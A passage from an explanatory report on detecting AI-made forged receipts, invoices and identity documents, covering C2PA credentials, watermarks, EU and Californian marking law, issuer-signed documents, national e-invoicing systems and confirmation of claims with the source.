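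Deterrence is weaker against someone who has little to lose. A stranger who applies for an account under a false name cannot lose a job over it, and may simply apply again elsewhere. If a check catches 90% of attempts, each independently of the others, he needs ten attempts on average to succeed once. Ten identity-card images would cost him about $150 at OnlyFake's price of $15 each. Ten attempts would cost ten cents at the one cent that Wu, Zhou and colleagues paid for each altered number on a receipt or form. Better detection therefore deters a forger much more when each attempt also takes time, exposes a real identity or risks prosecution.

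*The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* reaches a similar conclusion about hackers. In its model, a detection system benefits a firm only if it catches more than a critical share of attacks, and that share depends on what the hacker stands to gain and lose. Most of the benefit then comes from deterring attacks rather than catching them. Below the critical share, the system can leave the firm worse off.

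The $4.35 figure leaves out this benefit because it counts only the forgeries that the detector catches. *Audit Policies Under the Sentinel Effect* identifies the same omission in software that selects healthcare claims for audit. The software does not account for how audits change the behaviour of people who are not audited.

Successful deterrence can make a detector look useless. Suppose employees learn about the detector and the number of forged receipts falls from 1,000 to 200. The detector would then raise 180 true alarms and 19,996 false ones. Fewer than 1% of the alarms would be correct, and each review would save an average of only 90 cents. But deterrence would have prevented 800 forgeries worth $80,800. A manager who looked only at the alarms might cancel the reviews, and employees who noticed could start faking receipts again. This is one reason Dionne and colleagues stress commitment.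 The threat of an investigation deters people only if they expect investigations to continue even when few find anything.

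## C2PA credentials and watermarks

Pixel detectors look for traces that an image generator leaves by accident. The company that runs the generator can also mark images on purpose so that software can recognise them later. The mark may be a C2PA credential (a signed record attached to the file) or a watermark (a signal hidden in the picture itself). OpenAI now adds both to images made with ChatGPT, and since August 2026 the European Union and California have required many AI companies to mark their output. Checking for marks can catch a fake receipt with very few false alarms, but only if the generator added a mark and it is still there when the employer receives the file.

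### How a C2PA credential works

C2PA is a standard named after the group that writes it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. It is meant to let people check where images, videos, recordings and documents came from and how they have changed.

Suppose an employee asks ChatGPT for a photograph of a $90 restaurant receipt and uploads the result to her employer's expense system. In the terms of C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, the credential works like this:

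1. **Statements.** OpenAI's software writes statements about the image, called assertions. They can include which service made the file and when.
2. **Hash.** The software calculates a short code, the hash, from the image data and records it in another assertion. If anyone later changes a digit of the total, the image will give a different hash.
3. **Signature.** The software gathers the assertions into a claim and signs it with OpenAI's secret key. The assertions, the claim and the signature together form a manifest, which the software stores with the image.
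4. **Certificate.** A certificate confirms that the key belongs to OpenAI. Another organisation, called a certificate authority, vouches for it. C2PA (2025) notes that secure websites and PDF signatures use the same kind of certificate.
5. **Trust list.** The employer's software follows the certificate back to the authority that vouched for it, and looks for that authority on a list of trusted ones.
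6. **Check.** The software recalculates the hash, compares it with the recorded one and tests the signature. If everything matches, it shows the employer the statements.

The result depends on what has happened to the file since ChatGPT made it.

| What happened to the file | What the employer's software finds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A valid credential from OpenAI |
| Someone changed the total and left the credential in place | A hash that doesn't match |
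| An upload page discarded the credential | No credential |
| An unlisted company signed the credential | A signature from an unknown signer |

This software cannot distinguish a receipt that has lost its credential from an ordinary photograph that never had one. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains that C2PA reveals changes to the record but does not prevent its removal.

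The statements could help an auditor even if the employee admits using AI. If the receipt is dated 3 March and ChatGPT made the image on 20 March, she cannot have received that image at the restaurant. She may still have bought the lunch and lost the original receipt.

### What a valid credential proves

A valid credential shows that the holder of a particular key signed the statements and that the signed content has not changed since. It does not show that the statements are true, so the employer also has to trust the signer. It is easy to trust OpenAI when its credential identifies an image as made by ChatGPT, because OpenAI has no obvious reason to lie about it.

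A credential from a camera is weaker evidence for an expense claim. It can show that a particular camera took the photograph, but not that a restaurant issued the receipt pictured. The camera would sign a photograph of a printed fake just as it would one of a real receipt.

A camera can also sign a falsified image. Nikon released C2PA signing for its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025, confirmed a fault in it on 4 September and suspended the service. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the company then revoked every C2PA signature issued before the suspension. But Adam Horshack, who discovered the fault, showed that other checking sites still accepted falsified images, as heise online's *Photo news* reports. PetaPixel concluded that a complete fix would also need changes to the checking tools.

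The Nikon fault affected one new camera feature and came to light within days, so it is weak evidence of how often credentials fail. It does show that revoking a certificate protects only people whose software acts on the revocation. The revocation also covered honest photographers' pictures. A similar fault in credentials for financial documents could leave a lender with many genuine applicants whose documents no longer pass the check.

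Checking software also needs a current trust list. ImgKey's *C2PA trust list*, an unofficial guide, reports that an interim list closed to new entries on 1 January 2026 and that certificates based on it will remain valid for several years while signers move to its successor. If an employer's software has only the old list, it could treat a legitimate new signer as unknown. Certificates expire, but a trusted timestamp lets an auditor check years later whether the signer's certificate was valid on the day of signing.

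### Credentials in PDFs

C2PA's *Content Authenticity for PDF* (2021) explains how to apply the standard to PDFs. Software that supports C2PA stores the manifest inside the PDF as an embedded file. Each time such software updates the document, it adds a new manifest that refers to the previous one, so a reader can trace the changes.

A PDF can have both a C2PA credential and an ordinary PDF signature, but the software has to add the credential first. Adding a signature changes the file, which would normally invalidate the credential's hash, so the software reserves a space for the signature and leaves that space out of the hash. This method also works with encrypted PDFs.

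OpenAI's public checking tool accepts PDFs, images and audio files. OpenAI says the tool finds a mark only if OpenAI's products processed the file and a supported signal remains. The tool could expose a pay stub that ChatGPT produced as a PDF with a credential.

C2PA would help less with native PDF edits like those in the loan-reviewer study. Software that doesn't support C2PA can save a changed PDF without recording the change. If the bank's original had no credential, the altered copy won't have a broken one to reveal the edit. An image watermark wouldn't reveal it either, because a native PDF stores its words as text.

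### How watermarks differ from attached metadata

OpenAI has adopted SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind. *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google's account of the system, explains that a program called an encoder adds the watermark after an AI model has finished the picture, and a matching decoder looks for it later. Google can therefore use the encoder with any image model, but it has to be fast and must not visibly spoil the image.

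The watermark can also contain a small amount of data, called a payload, which Google adapts to different models and users. A C2PA credential can hold much more, such as a list of edits, and includes a signature that anyone with the right software can check.

For an employer, C2PA credentials and watermarks differ mainly in whether they survive on the way from the generator to the expense system. The table assumes that the generator added both.

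| What happens to the receipt image | C2PA credential | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the file exactly | Remains | Remains |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Does not transfer | May remain |
| A website resizes or converts the image | May be lost or stop matching | May remain |
| An upload page discards metadata but keeps the pixels | Lost | Remains |

A file can lose its credential without anyone acting dishonestly. Google's researchers write that systems often strip metadata by accident. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* warns that a credential can disappear when people upload or download a file, and that resizing, format changes and screenshots can break it. These are developers' descriptions rather than counts from a field test, but both companies know their own images well. Google also has an interest in promoting its watermark as the solution.

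A watermark is not certain to survive changes to a file. OpenAI says only that the signal "may persist through some edits or transformations" (*C2PA in ChatGPT images*). In a statement in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), the sponsor of California's marking law says that some marking methods cannot yet withstand compression, added noise or file conversion. The statement does not name SynthID, so it is not evidence that SynthID fails under these conditions.

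An employer can measure how often watermarks survive its own upload process. It could send 200 watermarked pictures of any subject through the same app and upload page that its employees use, then count how many watermarks the checking tool still finds. If the tool found 180, the true survival rate would probably be between about 85% and 93%. That estimate would apply only to the same watermark and upload process.

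Reading a watermark also involves more judgement than checking a digital signature, which either matches or doesn't. A watermark's signal may be damaged, so Google's researchers had to choose how strong a signal would count as a positive result and when the decoder should give no answer. A watermark check therefore has the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as other detectors.

The statement on California's law also mentions spoofing, which is making a file appear to have a mark it should not have. A successful spoof could make a genuine receipt look AI-made. This is one reason to ask the employee for a card record when a watermark appears, rather than treat the watermark as proof of misconduct.

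C2PA can combine the two methods. TechInformed describes "durable" credentials, which include a hash and a watermark or fingerprint (a code based on what the image looks like). If the attached record is lost, the watermark or fingerprint can help software find a copy stored elsewhere. But a watermark that survives small changes can't show that the receipt is unaltered, so the software still has to compare the receipt with the stored record.

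Watermarks have an advantage over pixel detectors when a forger changes a single field, which leaves a detector very little to examine. An AI service that returns the whole edited receipt can watermark all of it, however small the edit. An employer who detected the watermark would know that AI had processed the image, but not which number had changed.

### Which generators mark their images

OpenAI announced in May 2026 that images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API would include both C2PA metadata and SynthID, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Gets Serious About Detecting Fake Images* (2026). Other companies use the API to build their own apps, so an employee who used one of those apps could submit a marked image without knowing that OpenAI's model had made it.

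Google uses SynthID with several of its own generative models. ImgKey reports that Google and Adobe's Firefly image generator are on the C2PA trust list. The list lets checkers recognise a company's signature, but a picture from that company may not have a credential when someone checks it.

OpenAI's watermark arrived too late to affect the best-known count of fake receipts. AppZen's figure of 70.8% for the share of fakes made with AI dates from mid-May 2026, and PetaPixel reported OpenAI's announcement on 20 May. The count also does not show how many of the AI-made receipts had a credential. A breakdown by type of mark would show how many marks reach the checker in real claims.

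Open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers, are not guaranteed to mark their images. Their developers can include marking software, but the person running the model controls the program that saves the image. A separate encoder adds watermarks such as SynthID, so the model can generate images without them. A receipt from one of these models may therefore have no mark even if nothing was lost during the upload.

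### What a missing mark means

A valid mark is much stronger evidence than a missing one. Suppose an employer receives one million receipts, 1,000 of them forged, as in the earlier example of false alarms. AI made 700 of the forgeries, and 420 of those came from generators that add marks. Half of the 420 lose their marks before the check, so the software finds 210.

The software may also find AI marks on receipts for real purchases, because an honest employee might use an AI app to straighten a crooked photograph or replace a lost receipt. The table shows how the results change with the share of genuine claims that have an AI mark.

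| Genuine claims with an AI mark | All marked receipts | Marked receipts that are fraudulent | Unmarked receipts that are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 220 | 95% | 0.08% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 310 | 68% | 0.08% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,209 | 17% | 0.08% |

Before the check, 0.1% of the receipts were fraudulent. Among receipts with no mark, the rate is 0.08%, so the absence of a mark is little reason to approve a claim. The remaining 790 forgeries include some from other generators, some that lost their marks and some that people made without AI.

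In every row, a mark is strong evidence that AI made or changed the file, but the likelihood that the claim is dishonest varies. If many employees start using ChatGPT to tidy up their receipts, an employer that equates AI with fraud will wrongly accuse far more of them.

OpenAI's checking tool looks for signals from OpenAI's products, so finding none doesn't rule out an image from Gemini or an open-weight model. An employer might need several companies' tools to check one receipt. Showing staff a green tick when no tool found a mark would make a nearly worthless result look like approval.

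### What European and Californian law requires

The table gives the main dates. The European dates come from the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) describes California's original timetable. A provider is a company that develops an AI system and offers it to others.

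| Date | Law | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act | Providers of new systems must mark AI output and make it detectable. |
| 2 August 2026 | California | Providers with more than a million monthly users must add hidden marks and offer a free checking tool. |
| 30 September 2026 | California | The duties extend to publicly accessible generators of any size. |
| 2 December 2026 | EU AI Act | Providers of systems that were on the market before August must also comply. |
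| 1 January 2027 | California | Large online platforms must detect and display provenance data. Sites that host AI models may not knowingly offer systems without hidden marks. |
| 1 January 2028 | California | Makers of cameras and phones must let users include provenance data in what they capture. |

The EU's marking duty comes from Article 50 of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) let providers choose their methods, including watermarks, metadata and cryptographic signatures. The marks must work across different systems and withstand both ordinary changes and deliberate attacks, as far as current technology and reasonable costs allow. The guidelines accept fragile metadata as the only mark in a few low-risk cases, such as a car's built-in navigation system, which suggests that a public image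 generator will usually need something stronger.

The guidelines' marking requirement for a receipt depends mainly on whether AI changed its meaning. Cropping, sharpening and format conversion need no mark. Replacing something in an existing picture needs one if it changes the substance, which should cover changing a $90 total to $190. A PDF is harder to classify. The guidelines cover content that AI agents produce but exclude outputs that consist of a short sequence of numbers or letters. A provider could argue about whether an agent that changes one figure in a bank statement has produced a new document or just a number.

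Article 50 also requires people who use AI professionally to label deepfakes visibly, but it exempts purely personal use. The visible label is of little use against expense fraud, since someone who fakes a receipt is unlikely to label it as AI-generated. The hidden mark is more useful because the provider has to add it even when the user is exempt, as in the Commission's example of a personal Christmas card.

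Open-source systems must comply with Article 50, but the guidelines exempt a model offered on its own as a component. The Commission only encourages developers of such models to build in marking. A company that puts the model into an app must mark the app's output, but someone who runs the model privately may have no marking software.

A provider can show that it complies with Article 50 by following the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 June 2026. The Commission and the AI Board, a group of national representatives, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose. The code is voluntary, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling*, 2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's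 Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

California rewrote its AI Transparency Act less than two months after it came into operation. The new law, SB 1000, took effect as soon as Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026). SB 1000 dropped the minimum number of users and the requirement that providers offer an optional visible label. The text published by CalMatters (2026) requires a hidden mark in images that AI creates or alters, except for minor changes such as cropping and resizing. The mark must identify the provider and the system and its version, and include the time and date and a unique identifier.

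SB 1000 also requires the mark to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. Providers owe $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. The requirements cover images, video and audio but not text, so a bank statement that AI edited as a native PDF could fall outside them.

A provider that knows an identifiable licensee has disabled the marks must end the licence or send a formal warning within 72 hours, but it has no duty to monitor its licensees. This rule could influence a company that builds an app from someone else's model, but it is unlikely to reach an anonymous person who has downloaded a copy.

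From January 2027, California will also prohibit large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data, where keeping it is technically feasible. The rule, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), applies to data that follows a widely adopted standard. The law defines a large platform as a public social network, file-sharing service, mass-messaging service or search engine with more than two million monthly users, which excludes an employer's private expense system. The EU encourages but does not require services that pass on other people's content to preserve the marks.

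An expense system can therefore legally discard the evidence its own detector needs. Employers can prevent this by requiring, in their contracts with software suppliers, that the system check for marks before it compresses an image and keep the original file for later audits.

### The arguments for and against relying on marks

Supporters see marking as a practical defence against scams. Consumer Reports' *California Governor signs key artificial intelligence transparency bill into law* argues that California's rules will help people tell authentic from AI-generated content. The leaders of the European working group on marking, quoted in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), say the Californian and European rules are aligned. A provider might therefore be able to use one marking system for both.

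The strongest practical argument for checking expense claims for AI marks is that the check raises few false alarms. In the most favourable row of the example, the employer reviews 220 marked receipts and finds 210 fakes. At AppZen's average of about $101 per fake, each review protects about $96 on average, compared with $4.35 for the pixel detector in the earlier example. Even if one genuine claim in 1,000 has an AI mark, each review still protects about $17.50. The mark check catches far fewer forgeries than the detector's 900, but the employer can run it first at little cost and have its reviewers examine the receipts it flags.

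Most expense cheats probably do not think much about file formats, so checking for a mark can catch them even if no one examines how the receipt looks. The check will also keep working as the pictures become more realistic, provided new generators keep adding the mark.

Critics can point out that the people most worth catching have the most reason to use a generator that doesn't mark its output. A criminal who forges income documents for a $20,000 loan is likely to take more care than an employee who forges one for $32. If employers announce that they check for marks, some employees will stop forging and others will switch tools, so the detection rate among the remaining forgers will fall.

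Some of the strongest criticism of California's law comes from Senator Becker, who wrote both the original act and SB 1000. He warned that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic, whether or not it is. He was also concerned that companies might adopt incompatible marks that platforms could not read. SB 1000 partly addresses both problems by dropping the visible label and requiring marks to work with recognised standards, but a generator that ignores the law can still produce unmarked files.

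The check could catch more forgeries if more generators marked their output. A missing credential would also become suspicious if more genuine photographs carried camera credentials. The Assembly committee describes California's plan as labelling AI content "fake" and a large share of real content "real", then showing both labels online.

The second benefit will come slowly, because a missing credential is weak evidence of forgery until nearly all genuine receipts have one. Suppose that 0.1% of receipts are forged and that no forgery has a camera credential. If 10% of genuine receipts have one, a receipt without one has a 0.11% chance of being forged. At 95% adoption, the chance is about 2%, and at 99% it is about 9%.

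California's camera rule will not quickly make credentials widespread. It starts in 2028 and applies to manufacturers, so people may keep using older phones for years. Many receipts also arrive by email and never pass through a camera. Even at 99% adoption, a forger could photograph a printed fake with a new phone and get a valid credential for the picture.

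## Documents signed by their issuers

Marking AI output exposes some fakes, but an issuer can also sign its genuine documents with a secret key. This gives checkers a good reason to trust signed documents but no reason to trust unsigned ones. A forger who can make a perfect picture of a bank statement still lacks the bank's key, so the bank doesn't have to keep up with new image generators. How well this works depends on how many issuers sign and how checkers treat documents from issuers that don't.

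### Checking a sealed bank statement

An electronic seal is an organisation's digital signature. Like a C2PA credential, it uses a hash, a secret key and a certificate, but its signer is the source of the information. For example, a bank might seal a PDF statement showing a $2,800 salary payment, which a customer then sends to a lender.

1. **Sealing.** The bank's software hashes the file, signs the hash and stores the signature in the PDF, along with a certificate that names the bank.
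2. **Comparison.** The lender's software calculates the hash again and tests the signature. If the customer has changed $2,800 to $3,800, the hashes differ, even if the new digit has the right font.
3. **Certificate.** The software checks the certificate as it would for a C2PA credential, and confirms that it names the right bank.
4. **Revocation.** It asks the authority that issued the certificate whether it has cancelled it, for instance because someone stole the key. A trusted timestamp shows whether the bank signed before the cancellation.

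A lender that looks only for a "valid signature" message can still accept a forgery. Anyone can sign a PDF with a certificate in their own name, so a false statement could have a valid signature from someone other than the bank. The PDF format also lets people add content after signing, and the signature covers only the earlier version. Good software warns the lender about such additions.

A failed check doesn't prove fraud either. A website that compresses a PDF or merges it with others changes the bytes and breaks the seal, so the lender should first ask for the original file.

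The seal protects the file that the issuer produced, so a scan, screenshot or phone photograph of the statement has no signature. The lender's software therefore cannot use a signature to distinguish such a copy of a real statement from a forgery.

Issuers can keep some of this protection on paper by printing a code that contains the main facts and a signature. France's 2D-Doc standard does this for documents such as utility bills. Austria has required most cash registers to sign their receipts since April 2017, usually in a printed QR code that includes the date and the amounts. If an employee changed the total on a €19 lunch receipt to €90, the signed code would still contain €19. The employer's software has to compare the code with the printed text, because a forger can copy a genuine code onto a false receipt. Even a matching code does not show who paid for the lunch.

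Many issuers offer nothing of the kind. El Jakani and colleagues, who built TrustPaper, observed that most certificates are unsigned.

### Invoices that pass through the tax authority

Governments have their own reason to authenticate invoices. A business can usually deduct the VAT on its purchases from the VAT it owes, so a false purchase invoice can cost the state money. Italy, Mexico and Poland require businesses to put invoices through an official system, though the systems differ.

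Since January 2019, nearly all Italian businesses have had to send their domestic invoices through a state exchange. The exchange checks each invoice's format, delivers it to the buyer and passes the data to the tax authority, which compares the VAT that sellers declare with the VAT that buyers deduct. A buyer who accepts an invoice outside the exchange cannot deduct the VAT, so buyers have a strong reason to refuse one.

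In Mexico, the seller signs each invoice with a key that the tax authority, the SAT, has certified. An authorised company then checks the file and adds a second signature and a unique number.

In Poland's KSeF system, the seller uploads the invoice as structured data, the system gives it a number, and the buyer downloads it. Spider's Web's *Zaczynam doceniać KSeF. Pięknie spada liczba oszustów, mamy dane* (2026) describes a gang that took over companies' email accounts and replaced the bank account numbers on their invoices. That method does not work on a copy the buyer downloads from KSeF.

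VATupdate's *Over 35 million invoices issued in KSeF since mandatory e-invoicing began* (2026) reports that KSeF became mandatory for the largest companies in February 2026 and for most other VAT-registered businesses in April, and that the smallest will follow in January 2027. Ministerstwo Finansów, the Polish finance ministry, counted about 40.7 million invoices by 1 March. Companies and other organisations had issued 96% of them, about 1,000 each. Some 150,000 individuals had issued only about ten each, so a system can cover most invoices long before it covers most sellers.

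The January change also affects expense claims. According to Spider's Web, till receipts that show the buyer's tax number will no longer count as simplified invoices in Poland, so even the sale of a 3-złoty pen to a business will need an e-invoice. An employer could then get the record of a small purchase from KSeF instead of from the employee.

### Measured effects on tax fraud

The best evidence from Italy concerns a type of VAT fraud. An importer buys goods from another EU country without paying VAT, sells them in Italy with VAT, and disappears without passing the tax on. On goods worth €100,000, at Italy's standard rate of 22%, the fraudster keeps €22,000. The foreign exporter reports the sale in trade statistics but the fraudster does not report the purchase, so a gap between recorded exports and imports suggests fraud.

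Economists compared this gap in the 12 months before and after e-invoicing began. Their control group was goods on which the buyer already paid the VAT directly to the state, which makes this fraud impossible. The gap for other goods fell significantly compared with the control group, and it also fell compared with goods entering Greece, Lithuania, Romania and Slovakia, which had no such system. They estimated that e-invoicing had cut cross-border VAT fraud by €2.2 billion to €2.6 billion between 2018 and 2019.

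Italy's own estimate is similar. VATupdate's *European Commission authorizes Italy to apply mandatory B2B e-invoicing* (2021) reports a gain of about €2 billion from better VAT compliance, and another €945 million recovered in 2019 by stopping false VAT credits. But the economists' range covers only one kind of fraud and is still higher than the government's figure for VAT compliance, so both are best treated as rough estimates. Italy also detected around €1 billion of cross-border fraud in 2019 and 2020, after the system started.

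Neither estimate counts forged invoices. A trader who disappears with the VAT can issue authentic invoices, and the new system made this fraud riskier mainly because the tax authority saw the data sooner. The saving is good evidence that quick cross-checks work, but only indirect evidence that signatures stop forgery.

In *The Panopticon Taxman*, Lees and Jouste studied VAT-registered firms in Uganda that came under stricter enforcement of e-invoicing. Using a synthetic difference-in-differences design, they compared these firms with a weighted mix of other firms whose earlier trends were similar. The firms' reported purchases fell by 43% and their reported VAT liabilities rose by nearly 150%. This is what one would expect if many earlier purchase claims had been false, although some firms may have stopped claiming real purchases because the seller could not issue an e-invoice.

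The Ugandan firms also reported 39% lower sales. Lees and Jouste interpret this as firms starting to hide sales once they could no longer exaggerate purchases. In Peru, by contrast, *Digitalization and Tax Compliance Spillovers* (Bellon, Chang and colleagues, 2022) found that reported sales, purchases and VAT liabilities all rose on average, most strongly among small firms.

Poland has no comparable study yet, although the Spider's Web headline credits KSeF with a fall in fraud. The article cites a survey of 500 small and medium-sized firms for BIK, a credit bureau, in which 25.6% had encountered false invoices, down from 32.8% a year earlier. But the May 2026 interviews asked about the previous 12 months, and most firms had been under the mandate only since April. In the same survey, the share of firms that had encountered fraudsters posing as business partners, banks or other companies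 rose from 21.1% to 34.6%.

Other EU countries can now follow Italy and Poland more easily. European Commission's *VAT in the Digital Age (ViDA)* sets out the timetable:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 14 April 2025 | Member states may require domestic e-invoicing, under certain conditions. |
| 1 July 2030 | Businesses must report cross-border sales to other businesses digitally, using e-invoices. |
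| 1 January 2035 | Countries with their own real-time reporting systems must have aligned them with the EU model. |

The Commission, which proposed the reform, expects the move to e-invoicing to reduce VAT fraud by up to €11 billion a year. Most of the reform has yet to start.

### Passport chips, mobile licences and the EU wallet

Identity documents can contain signed data too. A passport chip stores the holder's details and photograph with a list of hashes that the issuing country has signed. The applicant scans the chip with a phone, and the checking software recalculates the hashes, tests the signature against the country's certificate, and compares the signed photograph with a selfie. A forger who puts his own photograph on a false card can pass an ordinary face match, but he fails this check because he cannot sign the new photograph as the issuing country. Many chips also use a secret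 key to respond to a new challenge at each reading, which shows that the data did not come from a copy.

More than 100 countries issue passports with chips, so passport chips are by far the most widely available of the three kinds of signed identity data. But a checker has to read the chip to benefit from it. Biometric Update's *Biometric passports now valid for US Login.gov remote identity proofing* reports that 170 million American passports are in circulation. When Login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, began to accept them, it asked users for a picture of the data page and checked the details against State Department records.

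A mobile driving licence is a state-signed file on the holder's phone. It contains a separate hash for each item, so the holder can reveal a date of birth, for example, without revealing an address. The phone also proves that it holds a key tied to the licence, so a screenshot or copied file fails when a checker tests the signature. *New ID type*, a notice from Login.gov, says that users of these licences no longer have to photograph a document.

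Twenty US states and one territory offered mobile driver's licences in March 2026, according to *Mobile driver's licenses now widely accepted at Login-dot-gov for ID verification* (Will, 2026). Of the about 71.5 million people who could get one, 8 million (11%) had. By September more than 20 states offered them, though uptake was still relatively low, according to *Mobile IDs are an ‘easy sell,’ but state leaders urge more education* (Teale, 2026).

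Many holders have few places to use the licence. Login.gov so far accepts it only from Google's and Samsung's wallet apps. More than half of California's drivers can use a mobile ID, but police and most state agencies there do not accept it (Hernández, 2026, *More than half of California drivers can now use a mobile ID*). NIST (2026) also said in November that there were few ways to use the licences. Its guidance for banks is unfinished. Ajmo, Brown and colleagues produced the first draft in March (*Digital Identities*, 2026), and NIST is inviting comments on a second draft until 20 December (NIST, *Digital Identities*).

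The EU Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app for signed versions of identity cards, driving licences and other records, is further behind. Every member state was supposed to offer one by 24 December 2026, but only three of the 27 had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quotes a Latvian official, Gatis Ozols, as saying that practically no country would meet the deadline. He may have excluded the early wallets because the Commission has not finished the certification requirements. A European bank therefore cannot expect most new customers to have a wallet in late 2026.

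### Genuine signatures on false claims

Shell companies can also use official systems to send invoices for work that was never done. Rzeczpospolita's *KSeF nie chroni przed pustymi fakturami* (2026) explains that KSeF guarantees where an invoice came from and that its content is intact, but buyers still have to verify that the transaction took place. The newspaper argues that KSeF has raised the risk of such "empty invoices" entering a company's tax records. That is plausible, because an invoice from an official system looks trustworthy and arrives whether or not the buyer ordered anything.

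In the summer of 2026, for example, someone used KSeF to issue a false invoice for more than 4 million złoty to the media company Kanał Zero and the firm of the politician Sławomir Mentzen. In *Dostałeś fałszywą fakturę w KSeF?*, Królak (2026) warns that any business could receive a false invoice, and that the issuer could owe 800,000 złoty in VAT, and as much again in penalties, even if the invoice was a joke. Because KSeF records who issued each invoice, fraudsters who use their own accounts take a large risk.

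Mexico has dealt with the problem for much longer. Patiño (2026), in *El SAT intensifica su lucha contra antifactureras*, reports that the SAT listed more than 900 "ghost companies" in about six months of 2026. In November it blacklisted 92 more issuers, of which 76 had not replied to its notice and 16 could not show that their transactions were real. The issuers' customers had to correct their tax returns or risk losing the right to sign invoices, according to El Imparcial's *SAT incluyó en su lista negra a 92 empresas* (2026).

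A recent reform lets the SAT investigate and block a suspected issuer within 24 days, as El Imparcial's *El SAT detectó 289 contribuyentes por presunto uso de facturas falsas* (2026) explains. A ghost company can send out many invoices in that time, and each would pass a signature check. Evidence about the business itself exposes these companies. The SAT's October list named suspects who seemed to lack the resources to do the work they had billed for, according to El Imparcial's *SAT descubre y exhibe a 76 empresas y personas* (2026).

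Someone who steals a company's key, or the login to its invoicing account, can issue invoices with valid signatures until the company notices and has the key revoked. Similarly, a person who deceives a licensing office with false papers receives a genuine, signed licence.

Infor.pl's *KSeF nie wykryje fałszywej faktury* advises comparing each invoice with the order, the delivery and past dealings with the supplier. KSeF's app also lets businesses report an invoice as a scam, but Szulc (2026) warns in *Błędne zgłoszenie oszustwa w KSeF może być problemem dla kontrahenta* that a mistaken report can lead the tax office to investigate an honest supplier.

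### The problem of unsigned fallbacks

Few checkers can insist on signatures, because many honest people have unsigned documents. Small employers hand out paper pay stubs, foreign suppliers use other systems, and some applicants have no suitable phone. Even with a national invoicing system, such as Poland's KSeF, some invoices reach buyers outside it. The Polish finance ministry, replying to a question in the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, explained that sellers deliver invoices to foreign buyers outside KSeF, in whatever way the two sides agree. Polish sellers who ignored KSeF and issued ordinary paper invoices faced no penalty in September 2026, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Skarbówka sprawdzi nieposłusznych przedsiębiorców. Może naliczyć im zaległość i odsetki* (2026), although the tax office had promised to check on them.

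A forger can use the same alternatives to signed documents. The table uses the earlier example of a lender with 10,000 applications, 100 of them forged, and a detector that catches 90% of forgeries and wrongly flags 2% of genuine documents. In the last three rows, 80% of honest applicants submit signed documents, and no forger can.

| Lender's policy | Forgeries accepted | Honest applicants affected |
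|---|---|---|
| No signatures, detector checks everything | 10 | 198 flagged |
| Accept signed documents, detector checks the rest | 10 | 40 flagged |
| Accept signed documents, confirm all the rest with the source | 0, if confirmation never fails | 1,980 wait for confirmation |
| Refuse all unsigned documents | 0 | 1,980 refused |

If the lender still accepts unsigned documents that the detector passes, signatures prevent 158 false alarms but stop no forgeries. Login.gov's mobile licences have the same limitation. They are optional, so someone with a forged card can upload a photograph of it instead.

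Wider adoption makes a stricter policy easier to justify. At 99% adoption, only 99 honest applicants would submit unsigned documents, compared with 100 forgers, so about half of the unsigned documents would be forged. Few issuers are close to that level, but a lender can already stop accepting unsigned statements from any bank that seals every statement and lets customers download the originals. Forgers would then have more reason to imitate banks and employers that do not sign, so the lender could concentrate its outside checks on those.

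## Confirming the claim outside the document

A lender that receives an unsigned pay stub can ask the payroll company how much it paid the applicant. Even a perfect forgery would not help the applicant, because the payroll company's answer does not depend on how the pay stub looks. Accountants and auditors relied on such checks long before AI. But the checks take time and money, and some very large frauds have succeeded because the fraudster controlled the confirmation as well as the document.

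### Four claims and the records behind them

Suppose the employee who claims a $90 lunch paid with a company card. Her employer can check the receipt like this:

1. The restaurant sends the transaction through the card network to the bank that issued the card.
2. The bank sends the employer a record of the restaurant's name, the date and the amount.
3. The expense software looks for a card record that matches the receipt.
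4. If it finds none, or the amounts differ by more than a normal tip, someone asks the employee about it.

A receipt for a lunch that never happened has no card record to match. Card data can also expose some frauds that don't involve forgery. If an employee cancels the $400 conference ticket from the earlier example, the refund normally goes back to the company's card, where the employer can see it. But the card record doesn't show who ate a lunch, and the employer may still need the receipt to see the individual items and the tax.

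If a claimant paid with her own card, a statement she uploads is another document she could have altered. To confirm the payment, the bank would have to send the data directly, with her permission. If she paid in cash, the bank has no record of the purchase.

For an invoice, companies compare three records. Suppose a company orders 40 chairs at €120 each:

1. The purchasing department issues an order for €4,800.
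2. The warehouse counts the chairs and records the delivery.
3. The accounts department compares the invoice with the order and the delivery record.
4. If the invoice gives new bank details, someone calls the supplier before paying, using a number the company already had.

The comparison stops invoices for chairs that nobody ordered, but it misses a genuine invoice that a criminal has copied with only the account number changed, because the order and the delivery are both real. The call is meant to catch that fraud. The company's staff control the order and delivery records, so an employee who can both place orders and record deliveries could invent a whole purchase. Companies therefore give these jobs to different people.

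A lender can confirm income with a payroll company, a bank or the tax authority:

1. The applicant gives permission and says where the record is.
2. The lender sends its request to the source.
3. The source makes sure it has the right person, for example by asking the applicant to log in to his bank account.
4. The source sends the data straight to the lender, which compares it with the application.

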